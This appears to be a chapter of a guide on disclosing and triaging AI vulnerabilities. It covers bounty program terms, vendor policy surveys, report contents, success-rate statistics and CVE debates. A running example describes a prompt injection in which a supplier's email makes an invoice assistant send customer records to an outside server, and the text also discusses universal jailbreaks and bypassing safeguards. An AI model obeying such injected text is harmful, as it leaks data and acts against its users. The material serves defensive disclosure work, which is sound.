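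Publication rights need more care than they usually get. Anthropic supports a finder's right to publish, but asks finders not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission. The policy sets no date after which a finder may publish without permission, so a finder who follows it could wait indefinitely. Google asks only for reasonable advance notice. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, its main reward program will also automatically publish reports submitted on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and finders can stay anonymous and propose edits. The published reports will give other researchers examples to learn from, but automatic publication doesn't help a finder if the vendor never fixes the vulnerability.

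### Legal and account risks

A finder who tests a company's system without permission risks a claim that they broke its terms of service or a computer-crime law. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of such terms can deter research. AI testing is especially exposed because measuring how often an injection works requires sending the same kind of request many times, usually with a script. A company can also close the finder's account, and the finder then loses access to the product and any chance of checking the eventual fix.

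A safe harbor is meant to remove these risks, but its wording determines how much protection it gives. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy. However, it decides in its "sole determination" whether the finder acted in good faith. It also requires finders to comply with all applicable laws, which does little to reassure a finder who worries that the testing itself might be unlawful. The promise doesn't mention account suspension. Because jailbreaks are out of scope for the bounty, it is unclear whether someone who tests one and reports it to the separate address is protected.

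No vendor can waive another company's rights. If a finder tests the invoice assistant with the small firm's permission, the test emails still pass through a mail provider and the developer's model. Either company could treat the emails as abuse, and the model developer might suspend the firm's own account. The firm should ask its suppliers about this before it invites tests, or give finders a separate test account.

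Longpre and Appel's article summarizes *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. The paper argues that many researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI either never report them or tell only one of the affected developers. It includes legal language for developers to adopt, which would commit them not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke their rules of engagement. This presumes that the researcher acted in good faith, the opposite of the presumption in a policy that lets the company alone decide.

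The paper also proposes a standard report, a Disclosure Coordination Center, and "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. The center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, such as model developers, hosting services and application makers, and set the delay before publication.

Developers and platforms have since adopted parts of this agenda. FLARE-AI, from 2026, is a standard report form of the kind the paper proposed. OpenAI's safety program, which opened in March 2026, comes close to a flaw bounty because it accepts abuse and safety risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, though it excludes general jailbreaks. HackerOne's program records now include a separate entry for an "AI safe harbor". Anthropic's is empty, but that doesn't show that the company refused one. When Anthropic (2026) merged its older disclosure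 program into the bounty in May, the old program's record carried HackerOne's "gold standard" safe harbor mark, but the "gold standard" entry in the bounty's record is also empty. Anthropic's own safe harbor text still applies.

The center has made less visible progress. Microsoft tells finders to take model vulnerabilities to OpenAI, so they have to do the routing that the center was supposed to do. It's hard to say how much of the other progress is due to the paper, since several companies were already expanding their programs when it appeared.

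### What 264 vendors publish

Piao and colleagues measured how common these policies are. They built their sample from product lists that Gartner, a market-research firm, publishes for nine AI categories, and merged products from the same company. They then looked for each company's policy in security.txt files, on three bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own website.

Of the vendors sampled, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even a security email address. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but a finder would probably have missed them too. About 40% of vendors ran a bounty, 16% had a disclosure program without rewards, and 21 companies gave only a contact. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

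Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Those policies were also more likely to offer some form of safe harbor (67%, against 18% of policies that didn't mention AI) and to commit to response times (65%, against 31%). Companies with experienced security teams tend to write longer policies and update them sooner, so mentioning AI probably didn't cause the difference.

The researchers then counted how often these policies placed each type of problem in or out of scope. Two of them coded a shared sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The denominators are small because most policies mention only a few types of problem.

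| Type of problem | In scope, of all mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Actions without authorization | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
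| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 of 7 | 14% |

These categories overlap. If instructions in a stranger's invoice make an AI system leak customer records, that is both prompt injection and unauthorized access to data. Every policy that mentioned unauthorized data access accepted reports of it, while four of the 14 mentions of prompt injection were exclusions. This is a good reason for vendors to define eligible vulnerabilities by their outcome, and for finders to describe their reports the same way.

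Vendors most often justified an exclusion by saying that the problem had no demonstrable impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said that nobody could reproduce the problem consistently, and two said that they couldn't patch it.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) tell finders how to report AI problems. Nine actively encourage such reports, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Another 29 add AI products or vulnerability types to an ordinary policy, and eight offer an unpaid side channel.
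- Silent vendors (115) have a policy or contact but don't mention AI. For 49 of these, the bounty platform's form has a category for AI vulnerabilities, though that doesn't tell a finder whether the vendor will accept one.
- Restrictive vendors (103) either have no channel or refuse AI reports.

The last label is misleading, because 96 of the 103 have no channel for any kind of vulnerability. Only seven explicitly rejected AI reports. (The counts don't quite add up, since 46 proactive vendors and seven refusals make 53 vendors that mention AI, not 48.) A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI won't necessarily reject AI reports either. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, yet the company patched a vulnerability in which a prompt injection could make its agent run arbitrary code.

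The study also ends in August 2025, and some of its classifications are now out of date. It lists OpenAI among the vendors with only a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues, which stopped being accurate when OpenAI opened its safety bounty. The sample favors established products, so small vendors that build on someone else's model are probably less prepared than these figures suggest.

### What the largest companies pay for

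OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000. Fortune (2023) reported an average payout of $1,287.50 across the first 14 vulnerabilities, with most rewards between $200 and $300. OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026 added cases in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do harm. OpenAI's announcement gives no amounts, but Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum at $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues reported with clear steps for reducing the risk.

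Anthropic's bounty covers its infrastructure and code. Its public policy has no table of payments, but under its rules several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single bounty, and a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation may earn $100.

Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). The program's highest reward is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini or Search (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). It pays up to $15,000 for attacks that leak sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

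Google's bug bounty program probably pays for prompt injection based on what the attack achieves. Getting Gemini to write something odd would earn nothing, but an attack like the calendar invitation that copied a user's private meetings into a new event would appear to qualify as a data leak. This would explain why SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* describes it as one of the program's main concerns.

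Microsoft pays between $100 and $30,000 for vulnerabilities in the consumer version of Copilot, under terms it last revised in October 2026. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. The highest rewards, $30,000 for a critical case, go to unsafe deserialization and code injection, which are ordinary software faults that turn a model's output into running code. Manipulating the model's inference earns at most $8,000. Microsoft pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the person who typed it, or for extracting the model's standing instructions.

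EchoLeak affected a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's dedicated bounty for that product ran only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Someone who finds a vulnerability outside such an event may still qualify under Microsoft's general terms. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products, and to third-party or open-source code that affects them.

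Open-source maintainers have less to offer, and one of the main outside sources of money has shrunk. Under Google's 2025 rules, the bounty program for its own open-source software, which isn't specific to AI, divides projects into tiers and pays more for the sensitive ones. Google has temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the program. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) and *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) both attribute this to a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a popular framework can still try reporting it to a large company that uses the framework. Microsoft's Copilot bounty terms, for example, cover open-source components if the finder shows an effect on Copilot. The finder then gets paid,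 but the framework's volunteers still have to write the fix.

| Program and date of terms | Pays for | Excludes | Published amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information | General jailbreaks | None in the announcement; up to $7,500 according to Briefly |
| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No table; $100 for some reports |
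| Google AI program, October 2025 | Changes to a victim's account or data, data leaks, model theft | Jailbreaks and other content issues | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft Copilot, October 2026 | Software faults and some manipulation of the model | Self-only injections, content issues, OpenAI model flaws | $100 to $30,000 |
| Google open-source program, October 2026 | Product vulnerability reports suspended | | |

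Total payouts for AI vulnerabilities are still modest. TechRadar reports that Google paid $17.1 million in bounties in 2025, including $350,000, or about 2%, through its new AI program, though that program had been open for less than three months. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

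### Paying for jailbreaks

All four companies exclude jailbreaks from their main public bounties for AI products, and Google has explained its reasons most fully. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* points out that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to say who has been harmed. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters if only the first reporter gets paid, and there may be infinitely many jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote a related argument from OpenAI that model safety issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that a company can fix directly.

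Google states in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". It is explaining why abuse needs protections that limit it at scale, whereas a security vulnerability needs a repair. Piao and colleagues, who took their title from the statement, read it more broadly, as a sign that vendors ship products they know they can't fully fix. Google set up a separate reward program for abuse reports, so the statement supports treating abuse differently, but it isn't an argument against accepting or paying for reports of it.

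One reason to pay for reports of jailbreaks is that a jailbreak confined to one user's session can still harm other people, for example if the model helps that user make a biological weapon. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK's AI Security Institute with the National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far cyber security methods can reduce risks in generative AI. The two bodies see value in bounties for bypassing a model's safeguards, under certain conditions.

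OpenAI and Anthropic run such bounties, with tight limits. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants had to find a single prompt that would get one model, in one product, to answer five set questions about biological risks without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first applicant to succeed on all five. It has since made the program permanent, though still private, and raised the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, 2026, and the program continues with GPT-5.6 and later models. Anthropic earlier offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that consistently gets past the safeguards across many topics, in an unreleased system.

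These limits address Google's objections fairly well. The company running the bounty chooses a subject where a bypass could hurt third parties, so it doesn't have to establish harm case by case. A fixed set of questions gives a clear test of success, and paying only the first person to pass avoids most disputes over duplicates. A universal jailbreak is also much rarer than a phrasing that works once.

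The objection about repair is harder to answer, since retraining against one universal jailbreak may not stop the next. Anthropic's current model safety program suggests a different justification for bounties. Its stated aims are to find universal jailbreaks, continuously assess its safeguards, and test whether its monitoring detects attacks. Bounties paid for these purposes help a company measure how hard its defenses are to beat, which is useful even if no single report leads to a lasting fix. Paying for every rude or inaccurate answer would be much less useful.

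Vendors should give people somewhere to report content problems and should track the trends, whether or not they pay bounties for those reports. Piao and colleagues, who recommend this, found that discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the 320 publicly reported incidents they linked to vendors in their sample, while just 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerability reports. The incident figures come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so they overstate visible problems compared with quiet data leaks, but the recommendation is still reasonable and fairly inexpensive to follow.

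### A minimum policy for a small framework project

Suppose two volunteers maintain the open-source framework that the invoice assistant uses. They have no lawyer, no budget and no hosted service. A policy like the following, kept in the project's repository, would cover what a finder needs to know.

| Part | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Contact | Please report vulnerabilities to the security address in this file, and not in a public issue. Both maintainers read it. |
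| Systems covered | The current release and the one before it. Reports about a model or an application should go to its own vendor. If the owner is unclear, the maintainers will help to find them. |
| Eligible | Any way for outside text, including a model's reply, to make the framework run code, reach files outside the permitted folder, reveal secrets or load a forbidden object. |
| Not eligible | Wrong or harmful model output, and injections that change only what the model writes. |
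| Testing | Finders use their own machines, accounts and invented data. They reproduce the problem on a supported release before reporting it, even if an AI tool found it. |
| Response | The maintainers reply within seven days and give a first assessment within 30. A finder who hears nothing for two weeks may contact CERT/CC. |
| Publication | The maintainers publish an advisory with the fix and credit the finder if the finder agrees. The finder may publish after 90 days even if there is no fix, or sooner if attacks have begun. |
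| Safe harbor | The maintainers will not take legal action against anyone who follows these rules in good faith, or exclude them from the project for doing so. An honest mistake does not cancel this promise. |

The main AI-specific wording is "including a model's reply". Without it, a maintainer might reject a report like the one about LangChain's saved objects on the grounds that the dangerous data came from the developer's own model. The exclusion covers injections that the framework can't prevent.

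The seven-day deadline is longer than Anthropic's three business days because volunteers have jobs and holidays, and a deadline they can meet is more useful to a finder. The 90-day limit follows Project Zero's convention and prevents a report from disappearing if both maintainers lose interest. The safe harbor can be short because finders run the framework on their own computers, and its open-source license already lets them study and change the code. A hosted product would need fuller terms covering accounts, customer data and outside services.

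The project shouldn't offer a bounty at first. Even if a sponsor supplied the money, the two volunteers would have to judge every claim, and Google has just suspended part of a much better-staffed program because of the volume of reports. They can offer credit in the advisory and tell finders if a company that uses the framework pays for vulnerabilities in it. Before they publish the policy, one of them should email the security address from an outside account and check that the message reaches them both.

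## Writing and sending a report that can be acted on

A vendor has to reproduce a vulnerability from what the finder wrote, perhaps weeks later and on a different version. For ordinary software, the version number and the steps are often enough. An AI product can behave differently with another model or setting, or on another try, so the finder has more to record. It is best to record these details while testing, because a hosted product may change before the report is finished.

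### What the report contains

Templates for ordinary software are a good start. Under the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software*, a report should include the affected versions, the steps and equipment needed, the root cause if the finder knows it, and any deadline. CERT/CC's report template includes a question about what an attacker gains that they didn't have before. In the invoice case, a stranger with no account gains customer records, but a clerk who tricks the assistant into showing records they could already look up gains nothing. A vendor would be right to treat a report of the clerk's case differently.

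A report on the invoice assistant might contain the following:

| Part | What the finder writes |
|---|---|
| Summary | Text in a supplier's email can make the assistant send customer records to an outside server. The clerk only has to ask for a summary of the week's invoices. |
| Product and time | The assistant's version, with the date and hours of the tests in UTC |
| Model | The exact name and version in the trace, or "unknown" if the product hides them |
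| Access route | The web application, with an ordinary customer account |
| Framework and tools | Versions of the framework, both connectors and the web-request tool |
| Settings | Defaults throughout, web requests on, no approval step, a new session for every trial |
| Permissions | The database account could read every record in the test database |
| Trace | The full record of one leak, from the email's arrival to the web request, with session identifiers for the rest |
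| Consequence | Anyone who can email the accounts department can obtain any record that the database account can read |
| Trials | 14 leaks in 50 trials with the same email; none in 50 with the passage removed |
| Publication | Nobody else knows yet; the finder plans to publish in 90 days |

The access route matters because a model may run under one harness on the developer's website and another inside a customer's product. Permissions belong in the report because an engineer who tests with a more restricted database account may see no leak and close the case. Session identifiers let a vendor find the reported events in its own logs, which is why several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for them.

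A script that runs the trials can record most of this automatically. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which tests defenses against indirect prompt injection, describes software that writes a manifest for each run. The manifest lists the model, its output settings, the package versions, the exact version of the code and a digital fingerprint of the test cases. Each scenario also has a separate trace. With these files, others can check the published figures without access to the model.

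An outsider won't be able to fill in some of the table's entries, and "unknown" is more useful to the vendor than a guess. In August 2024, 495 hackers at the DEF CON security conference looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful answers. While processing the reports, the organizers discovered that they had set WildGuard to ask OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, although it could have issued a guaranteed refusal. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that participants couldn't see this setting, though many of their reports directly or indirectly reflected it. A finder should therefore describe what happened in one paragraph and suggest a cause in another, so that the vendor doesn't dismiss a correct observation because the suggested cause is wrong.

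Before sending the report, the finder should also rerun the test using only the written instructions. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bug bounty reports are judged invalid, describes a growing number of spam and AI-generated reports that make real vulnerabilities harder to spot. A finder who used an AI tool to find the problem can say so and add that they confirmed it themselves.

### How often the attack works

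The DEF CON participants submitted 200 reports, and the vendor's panel sent most of them back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the report gave a single example of a known kind of failure and no evidence that it was systematic. One participant, a security engineer, began with individual prompts that got harmful answers and was frustrated when the panel found them insufficient. After several discussions, he produced broader demonstrations and became one of the event's more successful participants, earning $2,350. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a flaw report is a scientific argument and that judging one is a small peer review.

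Their standard was designed for claims about a model's general behavior and would be too strict for the invoice leak. One leak proves that the harness lets customer records reach an outside server, and the software firm should start work on that basis. But one leak is weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds, and it doesn't show which part of the email caused the leak.

The same system can give different results on identical tasks. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had an AI agent try to reproduce 100 known Linux vulnerabilities in two runs with the same settings. The agent succeeded on 56 tasks in the first run and 52 in the second, but 18 tasks succeeded in only one of the two, so a single attempt at any of those could have been misleading. Comparisons are even less stable. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which studies models that search for vulnerabilities, one difference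 between two setups for GPT-5.5 was −17 in the first run and +5 in the second. A finder who believes that an update made a product more vulnerable needs to test both versions repeatedly.

Finders can also mislead themselves by choosing which attempts to count. Suppose someone tries 40 different wordings once each, and each works 5% of the time. There is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed, and the finder may mistake it for an especially powerful attack. To avoid this, the finder should choose one wording, run a new set of trials and report every result, including the failures. At DEF CON the software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not show the panel only selected exchanges.

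For the invoice assistant, the finder uses the same email and clerk's request in every trial, and decides in advance to count a leak only when an invented customer record reaches the finder's own server. Each trial starts in a new session because notes saved from an earlier one could affect the result. The finder runs 50 trials and counts 14 leaks, a success rate of 28%. Another 50 trials with the suspicious passage removed produce no leaks, which is good evidence that the passage causes them.

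The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 28%, because 50 trials are only a sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for success rates. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

```
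center     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here *p* is 0.28 and *n* is 50. The center is 0.296 and the half-width is 0.121, so the interval runs from about 17% to 42%. The report can say "14 leaks in 50 trials (28%, 95% Wilson interval 17% to 42%)". It should always include the raw counts, because a reader can calculate everything else from them.

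A simpler formula in many textbooks is unreliable when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. If an attack works five times out of five, that formula gives a rate of 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. More trials narrow the range, but slowly. Three leaks in ten trials would give 11% to 60%, and 56 in 200 would give 22% to 35%. Fifty trials is a reasonable compromise for a first report, since the vendor will run its own tests.

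The whole interval is below the 50% success rate that OpenAI's safety program requires for reports of a hijacked agent, but the leak is still serious because a stranger can send the email many times. The interval applies only to this email, this model and these settings, and an attacker who keeps rewording the passage may succeed more often.

### Stopping at proof of access

Fifty trials would be hard to justify on other people's data, so the finder of the invoice leak can fill a test database with fictitious customers and give each one a distinctive value, such as a made-up reference number. If that number appears in the receiving server's log, the finder can prove the leak and identify the record without exposing a real person. The receiving server should belong to the finder, because a public website that displays incoming requests would reveal the method to anyone watching.

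A finder who discovers a leak in a live product and has no test database should stop after one success, report it as a single observation, and ask the vendor to measure how often the leak occurs in an isolated copy. This makes the report less precise, but avoiding further extraction of real records matters more. Similarly, a finder can demonstrate code execution with a harmless action, such as creating an empty file. Reading passwords or moving on to other machines would show little more about the original fault and could take the finder outside the vendor's safe harbor.

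If real data appears despite these precautions, the finder should stop, note what kind of data it was and roughly how many people it concerned, and tell the vendor immediately. The data itself doesn't need to be in the report. Traces need extra care because they can contain access keys and private messages unrelated to the vulnerability. Replacing each sensitive value with a consistent label, such as "customer A" or "key 1", hides it while still letting an engineer follow it from step to step.

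OpenSSF advises setting up a secure channel with the right person before sending a working demonstration. Until then, a short message can name the product and the type of consequence. It is also sensible to prepare public and restricted versions of the evidence, as *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) did for failures it found in several companies' models. Its public version has the method, scoring rules and sanitized prompts, and the restricted one has the full transcripts.

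### What existing forms ask for

Many recipients want the report in their own form, and these forms differ. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI problems, run by developers, security organizations and public databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. The table shows some of the differences.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
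|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, security | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |

The researchers looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have probably changed since. They chose the systems for their prominence, so the results don't describe every vendor's form. They found five recurring problems:

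- Finders don't know which channels exist, or what will happen to a report after they send it.
- Systems accept different kinds of problem and sort them into incompatible categories. Google names four types of prompt attack, for example, but its vulnerability program accepts only three.
- Forms collect inconsistent information and often leave out details that engineers need.
- Recipients seldom pass reports on, so a finder may have to fill in a separate form for every affected company.
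- Few systems explain what to do about material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children made by an AI model.

Finders can supply some of the information that forms don't request. Recipients told the researchers that they need to know whether a finder has published or is about to, because it affects how quickly they must act, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include this question. A finder using any other form should put the planned publication date in the description. The finder can also attach the complete report to a seven-field form with no extra work.

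The experts disagreed about how long a reporting form should be. Finders wanted few questions, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and send it to the right team. A long form may discourage finders from reporting at all, but a short one can lead to weeks of follow-up questions.

### How FLARE-AI's form works

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, tries to satisfy both groups by asking only the questions that apply. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

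1. Has the problem already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because submitting the evidence could itself be a crime. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions come next. The invoice leak has harmed nobody yet but could help an attacker, so it should become a vulnerability report. If a stranger had already used it to steal records, the form would treat it as a security incident.

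Later steps cover the affected system, the consequences, the evidence and any plans to publish. The form offers "unknown" as an answer to questions that need specialist knowledge, a change prompted by the consultations. The finder can then download the report without FLARE-AI storing a copy, and choose whether to send it to anyone.

The download is in JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of information, or in JSON-LD, which also links those labels to published definitions. Software at CERT/CC or a model developer can therefore find the system's name and version without anyone retyping them. FLARE-AI also suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, based on the system it names.

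A well-structured report can still contain mistakes. The sample report in the paper lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, although according to its description the finder extracted part of two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program searching the system field would miss both. The sample also describes the problem's frequency only as "uncommon". The format allows statistical results but doesn't require them, so the finder of the invoice leak should enter the 14 leaks and 50 trials.

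The system is also unfinished. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the July 2026 release as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Finders should therefore check that each chosen recipient has received the report. Anyone who needs anonymity should also check the live form, because the paper describes contact details as optional in one place but lists a reporter identifier as required in another.

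The evidence for FLARE-AI so far is about usability. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research, and present no evidence that it leads vendors to fix flaws sooner. Most of the organizations they consulted were in North America and Europe. The form's list of questions is still useful to any finder, even one who sends the answers by ordinary email.

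### Choosing the first recipient

The best first recipient is usually whoever could stop the harm by changing their own software. For the invoice leak, this is the small firm that makes the assistant, because its harness allowed both the lookup and the web request. If the finder can't tell which component failed, the product's maker is still a good choice because it has the full traces and knows its suppliers. A model developer may see only a request that looks like thousands of others.

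When the fault is clearly in an open-source framework, the report should go to its maintainers. If they publish no security contact, OpenSSF suggests writing to the most active contributors, approaching a company that supports the project, or asking for a contact in the public issue tracker without describing the vulnerability. The finder should expect volunteers to take longer than a company would.

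It is harder to find where to report problems with a model's own behavior. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that among the developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper describes reporting a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. Both authors work in AI safety research and are campaigning for better channels, so their survey is not neutral, but the episode shows why a finder should set a date for contacting someone else if the developer doesn't respond properly.

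They also warn that the biological and chemical weapons bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which may leave it unclear whether a finder can tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but it requires no NDA and explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other vendors. Anyone who suspects that a problem affects several companies should read the terms before submitting, because the first report could restrict later ones.

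A coordinator is the better first choice when the finder can't identify an owner, or when several suppliers will have to act together. CERT/CC typically gives a first response within 24 to 48 hours, according to its *Request Guidelines*, although deciding what to do may take longer. CERT/CC can also receive reports through FLARE-AI. Its staff will review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If there are signs of an attack in progress, the finder should tell the vendor and any affected deployer they can identify at the same time, since a deployer can switch off web requests before anyone has written a fix.

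Whoever the finder contacts first, the opening message should list everyone else who has the report and give the date when the finder will turn to a coordinator if nobody answers. Two weeks is a reasonable wait for the small firm.

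## Deciding whether a report is valid and how serious it is

During triage, a vendor decides what a report describes, whether to act on it and how soon. Suppose the small firm that makes the invoice assistant receives the finder's report, in which a supplier's email made the assistant send out customer records in 14 of 50 trials. An engineer has to reproduce the leak, name the security rule it breaks, check whether somebody has already reported it and find an owner for it. The firm must also decide whether the leak needs a CVE identifier and a severity score.

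### From the inbox to an owner

The engineer sets up the reported version with the same model, settings and database permissions, and sends the finder's email. The finder's 95% interval for the success rate ran from 17% to 42%. If the true rate is 17%, ten attempts have a 16% chance of producing no leak, while 25 attempts have less than a 1% chance. The firm should therefore make at least 25 attempts before it records that it could not reproduce the problem.

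Even then, the report may be right, because the model may have changed since the finder's tests. The engineer should use the session identifiers in the report to check the finder's own trials in the firm's logs.

Next, the engineer has to name the rule that the leak breaks. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) uses CERT/CC's definition, under which a vulnerability allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters because few companies write down every rule they rely on. Here the rule is that someone who can only send the company an email must not be able to read its customer records. If nobody can state such a rule in a sentence, the report probably describes unwanted output or a quality problem.

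| Report about the invoice assistant | Security rule broken | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| It misreads the total on a long invoice | None | Asks the product team to measure how often this happens |
| A clerk gets it to show records the clerk can already open | None | Closes the report and explains why |
| A clerk gets it to write instructions for making a weapon | None | Tells the model's developer, which runs the safeguards |
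| A supplier's email changes the bank account shown for another supplier | Outsiders must not alter other suppliers' details | Handles it as a vulnerability |
| A supplier's email makes it send out customer records | Outsiders must not read customer records | Handles it as a vulnerability |

The firm would be wrong to close the report about the changed bank account as bad output, because the clerk may pay an invoice relying on the summary. The mistake is easy to make because the attack affects only what the model writes, and many disclosure policies exclude such attacks.

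To find duplicates, the engineer should compare causes instead of wording. Two emails with different text are one vulnerability if both depend on the harness allowing web requests to any address. A leak through an automatically loaded image is a separate vulnerability, even if the email is identical, because it needs a separate fix. A good test is to apply the proposed fix to a copy of the product and retry the attacks from both reports. The engineer should keep the evidence from a duplicate, since the second report may show a higher success rate or a newer affected version.

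The report then needs one named person responsible for it, in this case whoever maintains the harness. The firm can send the model developer a copy without waiting for an answer.

### The dispute over what counts as a vulnerability

The invoice leak is an easy case because customer records reached a stranger. Harder cases bring back the disagreement over whether AI vulnerabilities need their own rules or should be judged only by outcome. In triage, judging by outcome means asking which security property an attacker has broken. The usual properties are confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

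Cattell and colleagues argue for a separate process. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one mistake shows little. If a spam filter misses an email, or even thousands of them, the vendor may only need to add them to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter every time. In the cases between those extremes, no clear line separates an exploited model from an unexploited one, and judging a report may require statistics. Many serious complaints, such as bias against a group of people, also involve no breach of the three security properties.

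Other organizations want to keep the existing definition. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition, which requires a weakness in a product. A working group on AI reached a similar view in a draft playbook it presented to the CVE Board, which oversees the CVE program. It found that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA develops models as well as hardware, so it has some stake in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits most of the data leaks and code executions described earlier.

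Past decisions about assigning CVE numbers have been inconsistent, even for two similar flaws that each helped attackers get past a machine-learning filter. Cattell and colleagues recount that researchers found a way around Cylance's malware detector and CERT/CC published a notice about it, but it never received a CVE number. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter did receive one, although an attacker had to collect many examples and their scores to build a copy of the model before they could exploit it.

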